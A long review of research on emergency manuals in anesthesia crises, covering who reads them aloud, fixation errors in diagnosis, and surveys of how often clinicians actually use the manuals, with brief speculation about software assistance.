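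Reading every item aloud also catches omissions that reading only some items would miss. Medical Xpress' *Need to restore vital signs?* (2013) describes a cardiac arrest at Stanford that began as surgeons were closing the wound. A clinician named Johns, who had practiced briefly with the manual in simulation, waited until the first treatments were under way and then read items aloud so the team could check that it had done everything. His account shows the role working as intended in a real arrest, but it cannot show that reading aloud changed the outcome because there was no comparison.

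Being assigned to read the manual may also make it easier to speak up, because a medical student who reads out an instruction to turn off the gas is doing a job rather than challenging a senior anesthesiologist. Stanford trains everyone on the team to ask, "Would you like me to get the Emergency Manual?", which lets a junior member suggest using it without accusing anyone of a mistake. According to Stanford Health Care, the program adopted the question because many clinicians forgot to pick up the manual even after using it had become acceptable.

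### Cards instead of a reader

The list can also be divided so that nobody has to read all of it. Di Renna, Boet and Crooks (2013) proposed in *The Cognitive Aids with Roles Defined* that each member of a resuscitation team wear a large card listing their role and tasks. The leader could see each person's role at a glance, and the others could start without waiting for orders. Anyone without a card would stand back in silence until the leader called on them. This would reduce crowding and noise, but might also silence a bystander who had noticed a missed step.

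Di Renna et al. (2016), in *Cognitive Aids for Role Definition (CARD)*, tested role cards with 16 operating-room teams, and the clinicians liked them. Each team managed three simulated cardiac arrests, first without cards, then with cards, and then with cards after some teaching. Six months later, the participants formed eight new teams, randomly assigned to work with or without cards. The researchers found no significant difference in team performance. The lack of a clear gain is disappointing because practice should have favored the cards in the first session, where teams always used them after a round without them. However, the study was small and exploratory and could have missed a moderate effect.

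A card reminds its wearer of their tasks, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the whole list. If the person with the drug card were busy with a difficult vein, a reader would reach the drug line and notice that the drug had not been given. The lack of a reader may explain why participants felt that the cards clarified roles but their performance scores stayed much the same, although the study did not test this.

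### Who should read, and where the manual should be

Experienced users disagree about whether the leader should also be the reader. Huang, Sanchez and colleagues (2019), in *Best Location and Reader Role in Usage of Emergency Manuals*, surveyed anesthesiologists at seven Chinese hospitals that had competed in a simulation contest, and 114 of 133 replied. About 90% said they had used a manual in a critical event during the previous year. The senior physician was the preferred reader for 58%, a junior physician for 24%, an anesthesia nurse for 11% and an operating-room nurse for 7%.

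Huang and colleagues attribute the preference to responsibility. The reader may seem to lead for a while, because others act on what is read aloud, but has no authority over the final decision. They write that people in China generally hold the senior physician responsible for the outcome. If that physician also reads the manual, they must answer for the consequences of any line they misread.

This arrangement gives up the relief a separate reader is meant to provide. The survey measured opinion, and only among anesthesiologists, so it left out the operating-room nurses who might have to do the reading. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae list having a reader separate from the leader, when resources allow, among the things clinicians found helpful in early clinical use. *Anesthesia teams can leverage emergency manuals for patient safety*, from Becker's ASC, passes on advice to name a reader for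 each operation, such as an extra anesthesiologist, a nurse or a medical student with no other task. David Borshoff, who wrote another crisis manual, says in OR Manager's *Checklists help staff keep cool in the heat of an OR crisis* (2015) that a formal reader reduces the team's flow. He asks a staff member to fetch the manual and check that nobody has missed a crucial step.

Team size may explain much of this disagreement. When only two clinicians are present, the leader has to read the manual or no one will. In a team of six, there seems to be little reason for the leader to read, because the leader's judgment is what the team needs most. The leader can still take responsibility by confirming the page and accepting or rejecting each line while someone else reads.

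In the survey, 92% of respondents chose the anesthesia station inside the operating room as the place for the manual, 7% chose the resuscitation cart, and one respondent chose the anesthesia office. Anyone who fetches the manual from outside the room has to leave the patient. Burden and colleagues had put their aids on the resuscitation carts, and most trainees did not take them. It is unknown whether more would have done so if the aids had been closer.

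### What the reader does besides speaking

The reader first has to find the right page, which is harder than reading it aloud. At Stanford, the reader does this with input from the leader and the rest of the team. The manual's designers replaced the table of contents with side tabs, which saves several seconds. They also printed "Continued" on later pages so that a reader who opens the book partway through an event's instructions will notice that there are earlier pages.

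The reader also has to pace the items, because reciting ten without stopping leaves the team to remember them, which defeats the purpose of reading aloud. The reader has to wait for an answer to each item and keep quiet while the leader listens to the patient's chest or gives an urgent order. Knoche and colleagues conclude that checklists work best when the team has enough staff for one person to give the list proper attention.

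The reader also needs to skip what the team has already done, because the list may be half done by the time someone opens the manual, and going back to the top wastes time. *Modern Paediatric Emergency Department* reports Burian and colleagues' observation that many clinicians first handle a crisis in their own way, then consult the checklist for further ideas or details such as a dose. Burian and colleagues suggest grouping actions in colored blocks so that users can jump to the part they need.

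Skipping steps safely depends on knowing what the team has already done, and people often record this badly. *Checklist Design Reconsidered* (2020) compared 98 logs from a digital checklist for trauma resuscitation with video of the same cases. Some users left items unchecked after the team had completed them. Others checked off tasks that the team had not finished or had not performed at all. These false checks are the more serious error because they hide omissions that the checklist is supposed to catch, whereas an unchecked item only leads to a repeated question.

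Finally, someone has to notice when the page being read no longer matches the patient's condition. Borshoff recommends pausing periodically to review the patient in case the diagnosis is wrong. The Stanford manual includes instructions such as "if this happens, go to that event", which help a team change course when the patient gets rapidly worse. A reader might notice a mismatch sooner than the leader because the reader has less stake in the original diagnosis. But a reader concentrating on the text may see less of the patient than anyone else in the room.

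### Which of these tasks software could take over

None of these experiments replaced the reader with software, so we can only judge whether software could do the job by reasoning about the tasks. Speech poses little difficulty, since a system could read reviewed text at a steady volume without losing its place. It would be most useful where staff are scarcest, such as at night in a small hospital, but its voice would add to the noise of the alarms.

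Pacing the reading would be harder. Most simply, a clinician could say "next" or press a pedal, which would keep the team in control but give someone another thing to remember. A system that listened for completed steps would have to follow several masked people talking at once. If it moved on too early, it could skip an item the team had heard but not acted on.

Software might do better than a person at recognizing steps that are recorded electronically. With a connection to the anesthesia machine, it could tell that the volatile anesthetic was off or that the ventilator was moving more air. It could also time the five minutes between doses of dantrolene. It could not easily tell whether anyone had called the hotline, or whether the person mixing the drug had finished. When it is unsure whether a step has been done, it should ask the team. Skipping the step could leave an omission unnoticed,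 and repeating it as an order could lead someone to give a drug twice.

Once the leader names the event, software should find the matching page faster than a person using the manual's tabs, but if the leader names the wrong event, the software will show the wrong page. If it chooses the page from the monitor readings instead, it is proposing a diagnosis, which carries its own risks.

Replacing the human reader with software would also remove the job that gave a junior team member a reason to speak. That person might use the time to watch the patient, or might fall silent. A hospital could instead keep the human reader and give them the software, much as nurses operated a decision support screen in a simulation at Würzburg. This would still take up a member of staff, but the reader could judge when to interrupt and hear the leader's objections while the software kept track of the list.

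A modest function may be the safest way for software to help a team notice that the manual page doesn't fit the patient's condition. The software could call for a pause at set times, or when exhaled carbon dioxide kept rising after repeated doses of dantrolene, and then read aloud the alternative diagnoses already printed on the page. The team would still have to decide which diagnosis fits.

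## Fixation errors in experiments and incident reports

Reading a manual aloud helps a team catch missed steps, but a team with the wrong diagnosis will usually be reading from the wrong page. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) divides fixation errors into three types, which differ in how much a manual could help.

### Three types, with cases

In a "this and only this" error, the team considers only one diagnosis or solution. Ortega and Nasrullah describe a healthy middle-aged man who needed a breathing tube through the nose for oral surgery. A clinician watched the tube enter the windpipe, but the lungs were then hard to inflate. The team blamed bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways as in an asthma attack, and never considered that the tube might have kinked. The man died from lack of oxygen. Chandran and DeSousa (2014), in *Human factors in anaesthetic crisis*,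 recount a similar death. A cap from an intravenous drip set had blocked a nine-year-old boy's anesthetic tubing, but staff treated him for bronchospasm.

In an "everything but this" error, the team never considers the correct explanation, however many others it tries. An eight-year-old boy who needed intravenous feeding after an appendix operation received a mixture with ten times the prescribed potassium, and his heart stopped. According to Ortega and Nasrullah, the team failed to consider high potassium as the cause, and he died. A printed list of the standard reversible causes of cardiac arrest might have helped, since high potassium is one of them.

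"Everything is okay" errors occur when nobody accepts that there is a problem. Chandran and DeSousa give the hypothetical example of a clinician who blames a low oxygen reading on faulty equipment or poor circulation in the fingers when the patient really is short of oxygen. The closest real examples are in *Recognizing and Combating Cognitive Bias in Anesthesiology* (Tewfik, Rivoli and Harbell, 2023), which cites a series of patients who were catastrophically harmed because the breathing tube was in the esophagus. Clinicians had reassured themselves with chest movement and fogging in the tube, when the trace of exhaled carbon dioxide would have shown that the tube was misplaced. A manual can do little about this type of error, because people who think all is well have no reason to open one. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* cites a 2018 simulation study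 in which cognitive aids did not prompt clinicians to start resuscitating children in cardiac arrest.

Teams can fixate on a procedure as well as on a diagnosis. Elaine Bromiley was having nose surgery when her anesthetic team found they could neither place a breathing tube nor get air into her lungs by other means. Chandran and DeSousa recount that the team kept trying to place the tube when they should have moved on to an emergency opening in the neck. She died a few days later from brain injury.

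### How often fixation occurs

In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), ten residents, ten faculty members and ten private practitioners managed simulated emergencies on a personal computer. Of these 30 doctors, 63% failed at some point to revise a plan when the signs contradicted it. Only 40% recognized anaphylaxis, and even doctors with years of experience made serious errors. Those who gathered more information about the anaphylaxis case diagnosed it correctly more often. The extra information may have helped them, or doctors who already suspected anaphylaxis may have known what to look for.

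Stiegler, Neelankavil and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive errors detected in anaesthesiology*, studied a wider range of thinking errors. Experts and faculty reduced a list of more than 30 to the ten they thought most important in anesthesia. The researchers then watched for nine types of error while residents managed simulated emergencies, and seven occurred in more than half of the emergencies. According to TSA, a society of anesthesiologists, the most common were premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking it), confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports one's belief) and sunk costs (persisting because of the effort already spent). A resident who clings to a diagnosis of bronchospasm could be counted under all three, so the counts don't mean that residents made seven separate mistakes.

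Hospital incident reports cover far more than fixation. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) analyzed 200 reports that staff sent to an anonymous German system. Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant information, understanding it, and foreseeing what will happen next. Two experts judged that a failure of situation awareness lay behind the critical action in 81.5% of cases. They attributed 38% of all cases to failures of perception, 31.5% to comprehension and 12% to projection.

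Fixation belongs mostly under comprehension, so the 81.5% is not an estimate of how common it is. In one perception error, a physician on a noisy ward did not hear a beeper. One comprehension error was closer to fixation. An anesthesiologist assumed that a new syringe held remifentanil, an opioid painkiller, when it held only saline. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and the anesthesiologist deepened the anesthetic without success until the nurse asked whether anyone had added the drug. The levels are also hard to tell apart. The experts initially agreed on whether there was an error in 90% of cases, but on its level in only 67%. When one error led to another, they counted only the more basic one, so a comprehension error that followed from a perception error would not be counted. Because staff choose what to report, the figures cannot be used to calculate a rate per operation.

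The best count of fixation errors in real patients covers only one procedure, placing a breathing tube. *Incidence of cognitive errors in difficult airway management*, by Bordini, Orsini and colleagues, examined 2,801 cases from a registry of children who had needed at least three attempts. The researchers identified a fixation error in 11.5% of cases and some cognitive error in 17.4%. Complications followed in 39.8% of cases with a cognitive error and 25.5% of those without, according to *Sats Dropping, Head Rushing*, a commentary on the study from Don't Forget the Bubbles. The association remained after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 1.86). But the researchers used events in the records to infer what clinicians were thinking, which the commentary describes as the study's main weakness. Repeated attempts can result from a very difficult airway as well as from a stubborn clinician,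 and statistical adjustment may not fully separate the two.

### Why people hold on to a wrong answer

Fioratou, Flin and Glavin (2010), in *No simple fix for fixation errors*, studied the cause of these errors through insight problems, puzzles that psychologists use to make people fixate and to study how they escape. In the puzzle they used, which Big Think describes, the solver has four chains of three links each and must join them into a necklace for no more than 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. The obvious method is to open a link at the end of each chain and hook it to the next chain, but this costs 20 cents because four links must be opened and closed. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to join the other three chains, which costs exactly 15 cents. Big Think reports that 97% of people fail to solve it.

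People fail to solve the chain puzzle largely because they prefer moves that bring them visibly closer to the goal, and taking apart a finished chain looks like going backward. In Fioratou and Cowley's *Insightful thinking*, people with real chain links did significantly better than people who drew their attempts on paper, but the puzzle remained hard. Removing a breathing tube from a patient who is short of oxygen may look like the same kind of backward step, even when the tube is the problem. This is only an analogy, since the people solving the puzzle had no patient or alarm to attend to.

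A misleading introduction to a case is another suspected cause of fixation. Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, tested this with 34 junior doctors in South Africa who had recently passed a diploma in anesthesia. Each took over a simulated patient whose oxygen began to fall after two minutes because a mucus plug had blocked the breathing tube. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received a written handover that described the patient as previously healthy, and the rest received one that described poorly controlled asthma. The asthma handover was expected to steer doctors toward bronchospasm and delay the correct diagnosis.

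The median time to diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, but the scenario ended 240 seconds after the oxygen began to fall. The typical doctor in either group therefore ran out of time, and the trial could hardly have detected a further delay. The other results lean slightly toward an effect but could easily be due to chance. Nine of the 17 doctors with the asthma handover considered the correct diagnosis, compared with 12 of the 17 with the neutral one, and the asthma group took about twice as long to suction the tube.

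After the scenario, nine doctors in the asthma group and eight in the neutral group named bronchospasm as their leading diagnosis. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that doctors fixated on one diagnosis whichever handover they had read. High airway pressure and a silent chest may be enough to suggest bronchospasm, even when the patient's history does not. Only 13 of the 34 doctors removed the tube, which would have saved the patient.

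A visible fault elsewhere can also draw attention away from a blocked tube. In *Assessment of the Impact of Technical Incidents in Critical Situations*, a small simulation study in pediatric intensive care, teams quickly removed the blocked tube when nothing else was wrong. When the researchers added a technical incident, teams worked on reconnecting fluids and squeezed air from a bag into the still-blocked tube.

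*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) presents a mathematical model of how a wrong diagnosis strengthens itself. Doctors act on their leading diagnosis, and each action produces new evidence. But the more plausible the diagnosis already seems, the less weight they give that evidence. The diagnosis then seems even more plausible, and they give later evidence even less weight. The model builds on an earlier simulation in which Rudolph watched 39 anesthesia residents deal with a tube partly blocked by mucus.

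| How the resident worked | Residents | Diagnoses considered (average) | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis (average) | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adapted | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

The largest group of residents considered the most diagnoses, as the usual advice against fixation recommends, but still failed because they moved on before testing any of them properly. The successful residents considered slightly fewer but followed each one further, which let them rule some out. Rudolph sorted the residents by how they behaved, so the table can't prove that taking more steps to test each diagnosis would have helped the others succeed. It does suggest that a list of possible diagnoses will help more if each comes with a quick test. For a blocked tube, the test could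 be passing a suction catheter to check for resistance.

### Pages for a diagnosis and pages for a problem

Most pages of an emergency manual are meant for use after clinicians have made a diagnosis. Clinicians can use the pages for problems such as low oxygen without one, so these pages should be the manual's best protection against fixation, but clinicians may not open them.

Siddiqui and colleagues put 25 senior anesthesia trainees through 78 simulated emergencies in a children's operating room. The seven scenarios included malignant hyperthermia, anaphylaxis, a forgotten throat pack and an obstructed breathing circuit. All the trainees had learned about a set of checklists beforehand, either from a lecture or an online module with the same content. In about half the simulations, a printed binder of the checklists was in plain view.

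Trainees used a checklist in only 14 of the 78 simulations (17.9%). The form of teaching made no detectable difference (20% after the lecture, 16% after the online module), and neither did putting the binder in view (20% with it, 16% without). Trainees without a binder in view may have used the phone app.

The kind of checklist mattered much more. Trainees used the relevant checklist in 13 of 29 simulations (44.8%) when it was for a specific diagnosis, but in only 1 of 49 (2.0%) when it was for a general problem. Nobody chose a wrong checklist. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that trainees looked for a checklist only after they were confident of the diagnosis, which would explain both results. If so, they used checklists to treat problems they had already diagnosed and hardly ever to help make the diagnosis.

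Trainees performed better when they used a checklist, with an average rating of 3.0 out of 6 compared with 2.4 without one (p = 0.048). They also completed more of the required actions (52.1% compared with 44.5%), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.065). Neither comparison was randomized, since trainees chose whether to use a checklist. In all but one of the cases where they used one, the relevant checklist was for a specific diagnosis, so the higher ratings may partly reflect easier cases. The trainees also worked without the full operating-room team that the checklists are meant for, and a colleague with free hands might have opened the low-oxygen page.

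Software connected to the monitors could open that page automatically when the oxygen reading fell, without having to infer the cause or rely on a busy clinician to decide to look. The clinician would still have to read the page, and Siddiqui and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that would happen.

### A heart attack during a cesarean

*The effect of an electronic cognitive aid* (St.Pierre, Luetcke and colleagues, 2017) shows both a clear benefit and an example of its limit. In a simulation, twenty German anesthesia teams cared for a woman having a cesarean under spinal anesthesia. Shortly after the birth she developed chest pain and shortness of breath, her oxygen level fell, and her heart tracing showed the typical pattern of a major heart attack. The researchers made the signs as obvious as they could. Ten teams worked from memory. The other ten had an electronic aid on the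 anesthesia machine, with pages for 36 emergencies, and were told to use it once they had made a diagnosis.

Among the teams that recognized the heart attack, those with the aid carried out or considered 93% of the nine tasks in the guidelines, compared with 69% for those working from memory. When the researchers added six other useful tasks, the figures were 87.5% and 59%. The largest gains were in things that teams rarely thought of without the aid. Six of the eight teams with the aid considered whether the spinal anesthetic made treatment risky, since blood thinners can cause bleeding around the spine. None of the ten teams without it did. All eight teams with the aid knew the telephone number of the heart catheter laboratory, where cardiologists could reopen the artery, and none of the others did.

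Teams with the aid did not call that laboratory any sooner, probably because both groups already knew that the call was the priority. They called after an average of 340 seconds with the aid and 295 without it, a difference well within chance. The comparison is also slightly biased in the aid's favor. Every team worked from memory in its first scenario of the day and with the aid in its second, after a training session, so the teams that had the aid for the heart attack had already had some practice. The scorers could also see which teams had the aid. Still, when the researchers asked the teams with the aid which steps they would have taken from memory, the answers closely matched what the other group had done, which supports crediting the aid with most of the gain.

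St.Pierre and colleagues excluded two of the ten teams with the aid from these results. Both teams decided that the woman had an amniotic fluid embolism, in which fluid from the womb enters the mother's bloodstream, and carried out none of the critical steps for a heart attack. The exclusion was planned because the trial was about treatment after a correct diagnosis. According to the researchers' analysis, both teams focused on the breathlessness and low oxygen, then looked for confirmation and did not change their minds when the heart tracing and high blood pressure suggested a different diagnosis.

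With those two teams included and scored zero, the aid group completed 67 of 90 guideline tasks, or 74%, compared with 69% from memory, so most of the advantage disappears. This doesn't show that the aid caused the misdiagnoses, because teams were supposed to open it only after making a diagnosis, and two errors against none among so few teams could easily be chance. But a hospital also treats patients whose team gets the diagnosis wrong, so 74% may be the more realistic figure for its purposes.

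### What might break fixation and what might deepen it

A second opinion can break a fixation if the person giving it assesses the patient independently. Tewfik and colleagues describe an operation in which a patient with a history of asthma became hard to ventilate. One of several colleagues who came to help heard no wheezing and no air movement, yet another kept preparing epinephrine for bronchospasm. A newcomer then checked everything from the breathing tube to the machine and found the tube kinked inside the mouth. The other helpers said afterward that they had been too focused on helping to question the diagnosis. Ortega and Nasrullah therefore advise against telling colleagues the team's conclusion in advance.

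The same advice would apply to using an AI assistant. A clinician who asks it how to treat bronchospasm has already supplied the diagnosis, and if that diagnosis is wrong, the assistant may accurately describe the wrong treatment. Entering only the findings would be closer to asking for an independent opinion, although clinicians may also accept wrong advice from the system.

Without recommending anything, a shared display may help a team question its own thinking. The ON-TRAC project designed a large sheet for cardiac arrests on which the team records the patient's history, the treatments given and the possible diagnoses. After a year of use in a Dutch hospital, 84 staff rated its effect on team performance at 3.8 out of 5, and some comments mentioned better clinical reasoning. Staff opinion is weak evidence, and the project did not measure whether teams corrected wrong diagnoses sooner.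 Tewfik and colleagues found no published evidence for two other remedies, rules about when to stop gathering information and lists of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

There is better evidence that clinicians sometimes choose the wrong aid. Siddiqui and colleagues cite one simulation study in which 26% of pediatric trainees managed a cardiac arrest inappropriately after choosing the wrong treatment algorithm. They also report that a quarter of the teams in the day-surgery trial chose an incorrect aid. In their own study, no trainees chose the wrong aid, but they rarely used one at all. Urging teams to open the manual earlier might therefore increase both use of the manual and wrong choices, because some teams would open it before they were sure of the diagnosis.

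Opening an emergency manual to the wrong page could plausibly deepen a fixation, because each completed step feels like progress and a printed heading can make a guess look settled. The ON-TRAC paper also cites studies in which shared screens reduced teams' awareness of the situation by causing fixation and distraction. These harms must be weighed against a large average benefit. PSNet's *Cognitive aids in the management of clinical emergencies* summarizes a review of 13 randomized trials in which aids cut missed steps from 43% to 11%.

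If a team opens the wrong page, that does not prove the page prolonged the mistake, because a team with the wrong diagnosis and no manual would also give the wrong treatment. One student team noticed that it was using the wrong checklist and switched after 161 seconds, but nobody knows whether it would have recovered faster without a checklist. Researchers could test this by giving teams an ambiguous case and a plausible wrong diagnosis, then randomly assigning them the page for that diagnosis, a page for the main symptom, or no page. They would compare how long each team took to change its mind.

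## Interviews, surveys and roll-out studies of manual use in real crises

Real crises are too rare and sudden to observe easily, so researchers mostly ask clinicians about them afterward. Reported use varies widely. In one study, teams opened the manual for more than half of the patients in crisis, while in another, clinicians used an aid in about one in fourteen events.

### Interviews about 69 patients

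The higher figure comes from a study that Sara Goldhaber-Fiebert led at two large academic medical centers that had already introduced emergency manuals and trained staff to use them. The researchers interviewed 53 anesthesia professionals about crises between October 2014 and May 2016. They selected the crises using set criteria and counted those to which the manual applied. The interviews produced 80 descriptions of crises involving 69 patients.

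Teams used the manual for 37 of the 69 patients, or 54% (95% confidence interval 41% to 66%). In 59% of these cases, clinicians credited it with specific improvements in treatment, including helping the team notice steps it had missed. One such step was turning off the anesthetic during a cardiac arrest, the kind of intended action that people forget when interrupted. In 41% of cases the manual improved the process, for instance by letting the team check that it had done everything.

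Clinicians also reported that the manual lowered the anesthesia professional's stress in 95% of cases, helped teamwork in 73% and calmed the room in 46%. It may have distracted someone in 8% (three patients), but nobody thought the distraction had harmed care.

Clinicians did not open the manual for the other 32 patients. In ten of these cases the crisis was too brief for anyone to use it. In the 22 cases where there was time, interviewees identified key actions that they had omitted or delayed in 18, and said that the team had performed every key action in only four.

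The interviews don't show that the manual would have prevented those lapses, because a short-staffed team may both leave the manual shut and miss steps. Teams that opened the manual often found that they had already missed something, and teams that did not open it often realized this later. In both groups, trained clinicians at well-prepared hospitals often left something out when working from memory. Teams that did not open the manual may have missed steps more often than the interviews suggest, because they had no list to show them what they had left out.

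### A department where the aids stayed shut

*Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* (Clebone, Klock and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of clinicians in the University of Chicago's anesthesia department in mid-2016 and again in 2017. The department had no history of using cognitive aids extensively. Between the surveys, it put laminated cards in the top drawer of every anesthesia machine and marked the drawers with red-bordered stickers. It also gave a lecture to all staff, held monthly lectures for residents and posted large copies of the cards in a common area.

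About two thirds of the department responded. Respondents recalled 335 critical events from the previous three to six months. They had used an aid in 12 of 180 events before the roll-out (about 7%) and 15 of 155 after it (about 10%), a rise that could easily be due to chance. Clebone and colleagues give the overall rate of use as 7%, but these counts come to 8%.

Respondents explained in their own words why they had not used an aid, and the researchers sorted the answers into six categories.

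| Reason for not using an aid | Before roll-out | After roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or knew what to do | 60 | 57 |
| Not available, or forgot about it | 50 | 17 |
| Another person was running the crisis | 25 | 13 |
| No time | 14 | 19 |
| Used in another way | 15 | 16 |
| No reason given | 21 | 27 |
| Total | 185 | 149 |

Only the drops in "not available" and "another person" were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The department had solved much of the availability problem, but its clinicians used the aids barely more often.

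### How both figures can be right

Goldhaber-Fiebert's team counted only crises to which the manual applied, whereas the Chicago survey counted any critical event a clinician remembered. The survey's list included low blood pressure, low oxygen and an unexpectedly difficult airway, for which the new set had no card. These three kinds of event account for 132 of the 334 reasons for non-use, or about 40%. Treating low blood pressure without a card, for example, is not necessarily neglect.

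The studies also defined use differently. The Chicago category "used in another way" covers clinicians who relied on an aid they had memorized, looked at one later, or worked beside someone else who was using one. An interviewer asking whether the team used the manual might have counted some of these cases as use.

These differences explain only part of the gap. The share stays below one in five even if one leaves out the three kinds of event that had no card, counts every remaining "used in another way" as a use, and assumes that all 27 recorded uses were for events with a card, all of which favor the aids.

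Training probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. The two centers in the interview study had used manuals for some time, whereas Chicago's program lasted about seven months and, according to its organizers, mainly made the aids available. Memory and selection may also have contributed. Chicago respondents had to recall events from months earlier, and several people may have reported the same event. In the interview study, crises in which someone read from the manual may have been easier to remember or more likely to come to the researchers' attention. The confidence interval of 41% to 66% does not account for that kind of error. Neither study can show how much each factor contributed.

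A hospital that has just put manuals in its operating rooms should therefore expect a rate closer to the Chicago figure. The 54% rate is possible after sustained effort, in crises that suit the manual.

### Counting clinicians instead of crises

Most other studies measure something different, the share of clinicians who have ever used a manual in a crisis. In the pilot study of Stanford residents published in 2016, for example, 19 respondents (45%) had used the manual in a real critical event during the 15 months since its introduction, and five had used it at least three times. They used it most often for cardiac arrest. *Ayudas cognitivas en quirófano* (Figueroa-Caballero, Chávez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15 of the 19 users agreed that the manual had helped the team deliver better care, and the other four were neutral.

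The 45% is compatible with Chicago's 7%, because a large share of clinicians can have used a manual at least once even if they don't open it in most crises. At the rate of critical events cited earlier, an anesthesiologist with 500 cases a year meets about seven crises. If that person opened the manual in a random 8% of them, the chance of using it at least once in the year would be 1 − 0.92⁷, or 44%.

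In US veterans' hospitals, by contrast, 87% of the anesthesia professionals who answered a survey six months after the national roll-out of an aid covering 14 events knew of it. Half had consulted it as a reference, and 7% had used it during a crisis. The match with the Chicago figure is a coincidence, because this 7% is a share of people. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Macrae point out that nobody knows how many respondents had faced a suitable crisis in those six months.

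Another large academic hospital planned its roll-out in ten steps and aimed for most anesthesia clinicians to use the manual in some way within a year. The hospital asked about the manual on an electronic quality form that clinicians already filled in after each case. They answered the same day, which reduced the problem of recall. Within six months, 189 of 282 clinicians (67%) had used the manual in some way, 68 (24%) for patient care and 26 (9%) during a critical event. (Figueroa-Caballero and colleagues mistakenly describe the last group as having used it in non-critical events.) The hospital met its goal mostly because clinicians read the manual outside emergencies.

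In Mexico City, Figueroa-Caballero and colleagues surveyed anesthesiologists at the ABC Medical Center, which had kept the Stanford manual on its anesthesia machines for about five years. Of the 100 who replied, 51 had used it in a crisis, and 36 said they had never had a crisis there. About 80% of the respondents who had faced a crisis had therefore used the manual at least once. However, another 141 people received the survey and did not reply, and they may have been less interested in manuals.

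That problem is much worse in the largest survey from Europe and Canada. For *Use of Cognitive Aids* (2020), Blanié, Kurrek and colleagues emailed the members of the French and Canadian anesthesia societies in 2017, and 7% and 11% replied, respectively. In France, 56% of respondents knew what cognitive aids were, compared with 92% in Canada. Among those who knew, 38% in France and 44% in Canada had used one in real practice. Among all respondents, the shares were about 21% in France and 40% in Canada, a wider gap between the two countries.

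| Group | Had used an aid in a real crisis | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US veterans' hospitals | 7% of respondents | 6 months |
| Hospital with the ten-step roll-out | 9% of clinicians | 6 months |
| Stanford residents | 45% of respondents | 15 months |
| ABC Medical Center, Mexico City | 51% of respondents | About 5 years |
| France | 38% of those who knew of aids | Any time |
| Canada | 44% of those who knew of aids | Any time |

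In the first four rows, the figures are higher for longer periods, as they would be even if clinicians never changed their habits. The French and Canadian figures have no time limit but are still slightly lower than those from Stanford and Mexico City, perhaps because the latter two hospitals had introduced a manual and trained residents to use it.

There is less evidence on whether use lasts. Dryver and colleagues cite a prospective study, published in 2023, that reported sustained use in operating rooms six years after a manual's introduction. This counts against the idea that clinicians open a manual only while it is new. However, the study's title refers to "peri-crisis" use, which can include consulting the manual shortly before or after the emergency.

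### Free manuals and competitions in China

Chinese anesthesiologists have tried two ways of getting manuals into wide use. In the first, an online network of more than 100,000 anesthesiologists worked with a drug company to distribute 40,000 free translated copies of the Stanford manual to over 2,000 hospitals. *Free Emergency Manual Books Improve Actual Clinical Use During Crisis in China* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) reports a later survey of the network, which received 818 replies. Among respondents who had received a free manual, 70% had used one in a critical event, compared with 34% of those who had not received one. Recipients were also more likely to have studied the manual alone (97% against 55%) and to have taken part in simulation training (48% against 25%).

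The paper's title attributes the difference to the free books, but only people who applied for a book received one. Someone who applies for an emergency manual is already interested in using it, and probably works in a department that is interested too. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the book from the effect of that interest. Sending books to a random half of the applicants first would have separated the two effects.

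The second approach was a contest called Simulation Wars, in which each hospital wrote, rehearsed and filmed a crisis managed with the manual, and finalists performed in person. *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events* (Huang, Parus and colleagues, 2018) reports data from two of the competing hospitals before the contest and a year after it. The share of anesthesiologists who had used a manual in a critical event during the previous year rose from 30 of 45 (67%) to 41 of 48 (85%).

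The rise was just significant by the test the researchers used, but would fall just short of significance with a common correction for small samples. Most of the rise came from one hospital, where use went from 17 of 26 to 26 of 29, while the other went from 13 of 19 to 15 of 19. There was no comparison hospital, and manuals were spreading across China at the time, so use might have risen without the contest. The frequency of private study did not increase, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the contest itself made the difference. That is reasonable, but almost everyone had studied the manual beforehand, so there was little room for an increase.

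In the survey of seven competing hospitals on who should read the manual, Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of respondents had used a manual in a crisis during the previous year, but only 48% had reviewed one in that time. Either many clinicians open a manual in an emergency without having looked at it for a year, or respondents defined "critical event" or "use" broadly. Huang and colleagues note that anesthesiology training in China is not standardized, so clinicians may differ over what a critical event is.

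### Why manuals stay shut

Lack of access is the easiest barrier to remove. In the French and Canadian survey, 66% of French and 85% of Canadian respondents who knew about cognitive aids had them at work. At the ABC Medical Center, about a third of respondents discovered the manual by noticing it on the anesthesia machine, which suggests that placing it in view can attract readers without a campaign. But in Chicago, complaints about availability fell from 50 to 17 with little change in use, and in an earlier simulation, trainees used a checklist no more often when a binder was in plain view. An AI assistant built into the anesthesia machine would be at hand in every crisis, but clinicians might still ignore it for reasons other than access.

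One of those is unfamiliarity. In the veterans' hospitals, everyone who used the aid in a crisis had previously consulted it as a reference, and crisis users were more likely to have had formal training. In the survey on free manuals, 74% of respondents cited a lack of training programs as a reason for not using the manual, and 17% said they did not know how to use it. Hospitals often introduce the aids before training staff to use them. Among respondents with aids at work, only 23% in France and 27% in Canada had been trained before the aids arrived. Simulation centers do not always make up for this. Of 22 French centers that used aids in anesthesia sessions, all presented them in the discussion afterward, but only eight presented them before the scenario, when trainees could still have tried them in it.

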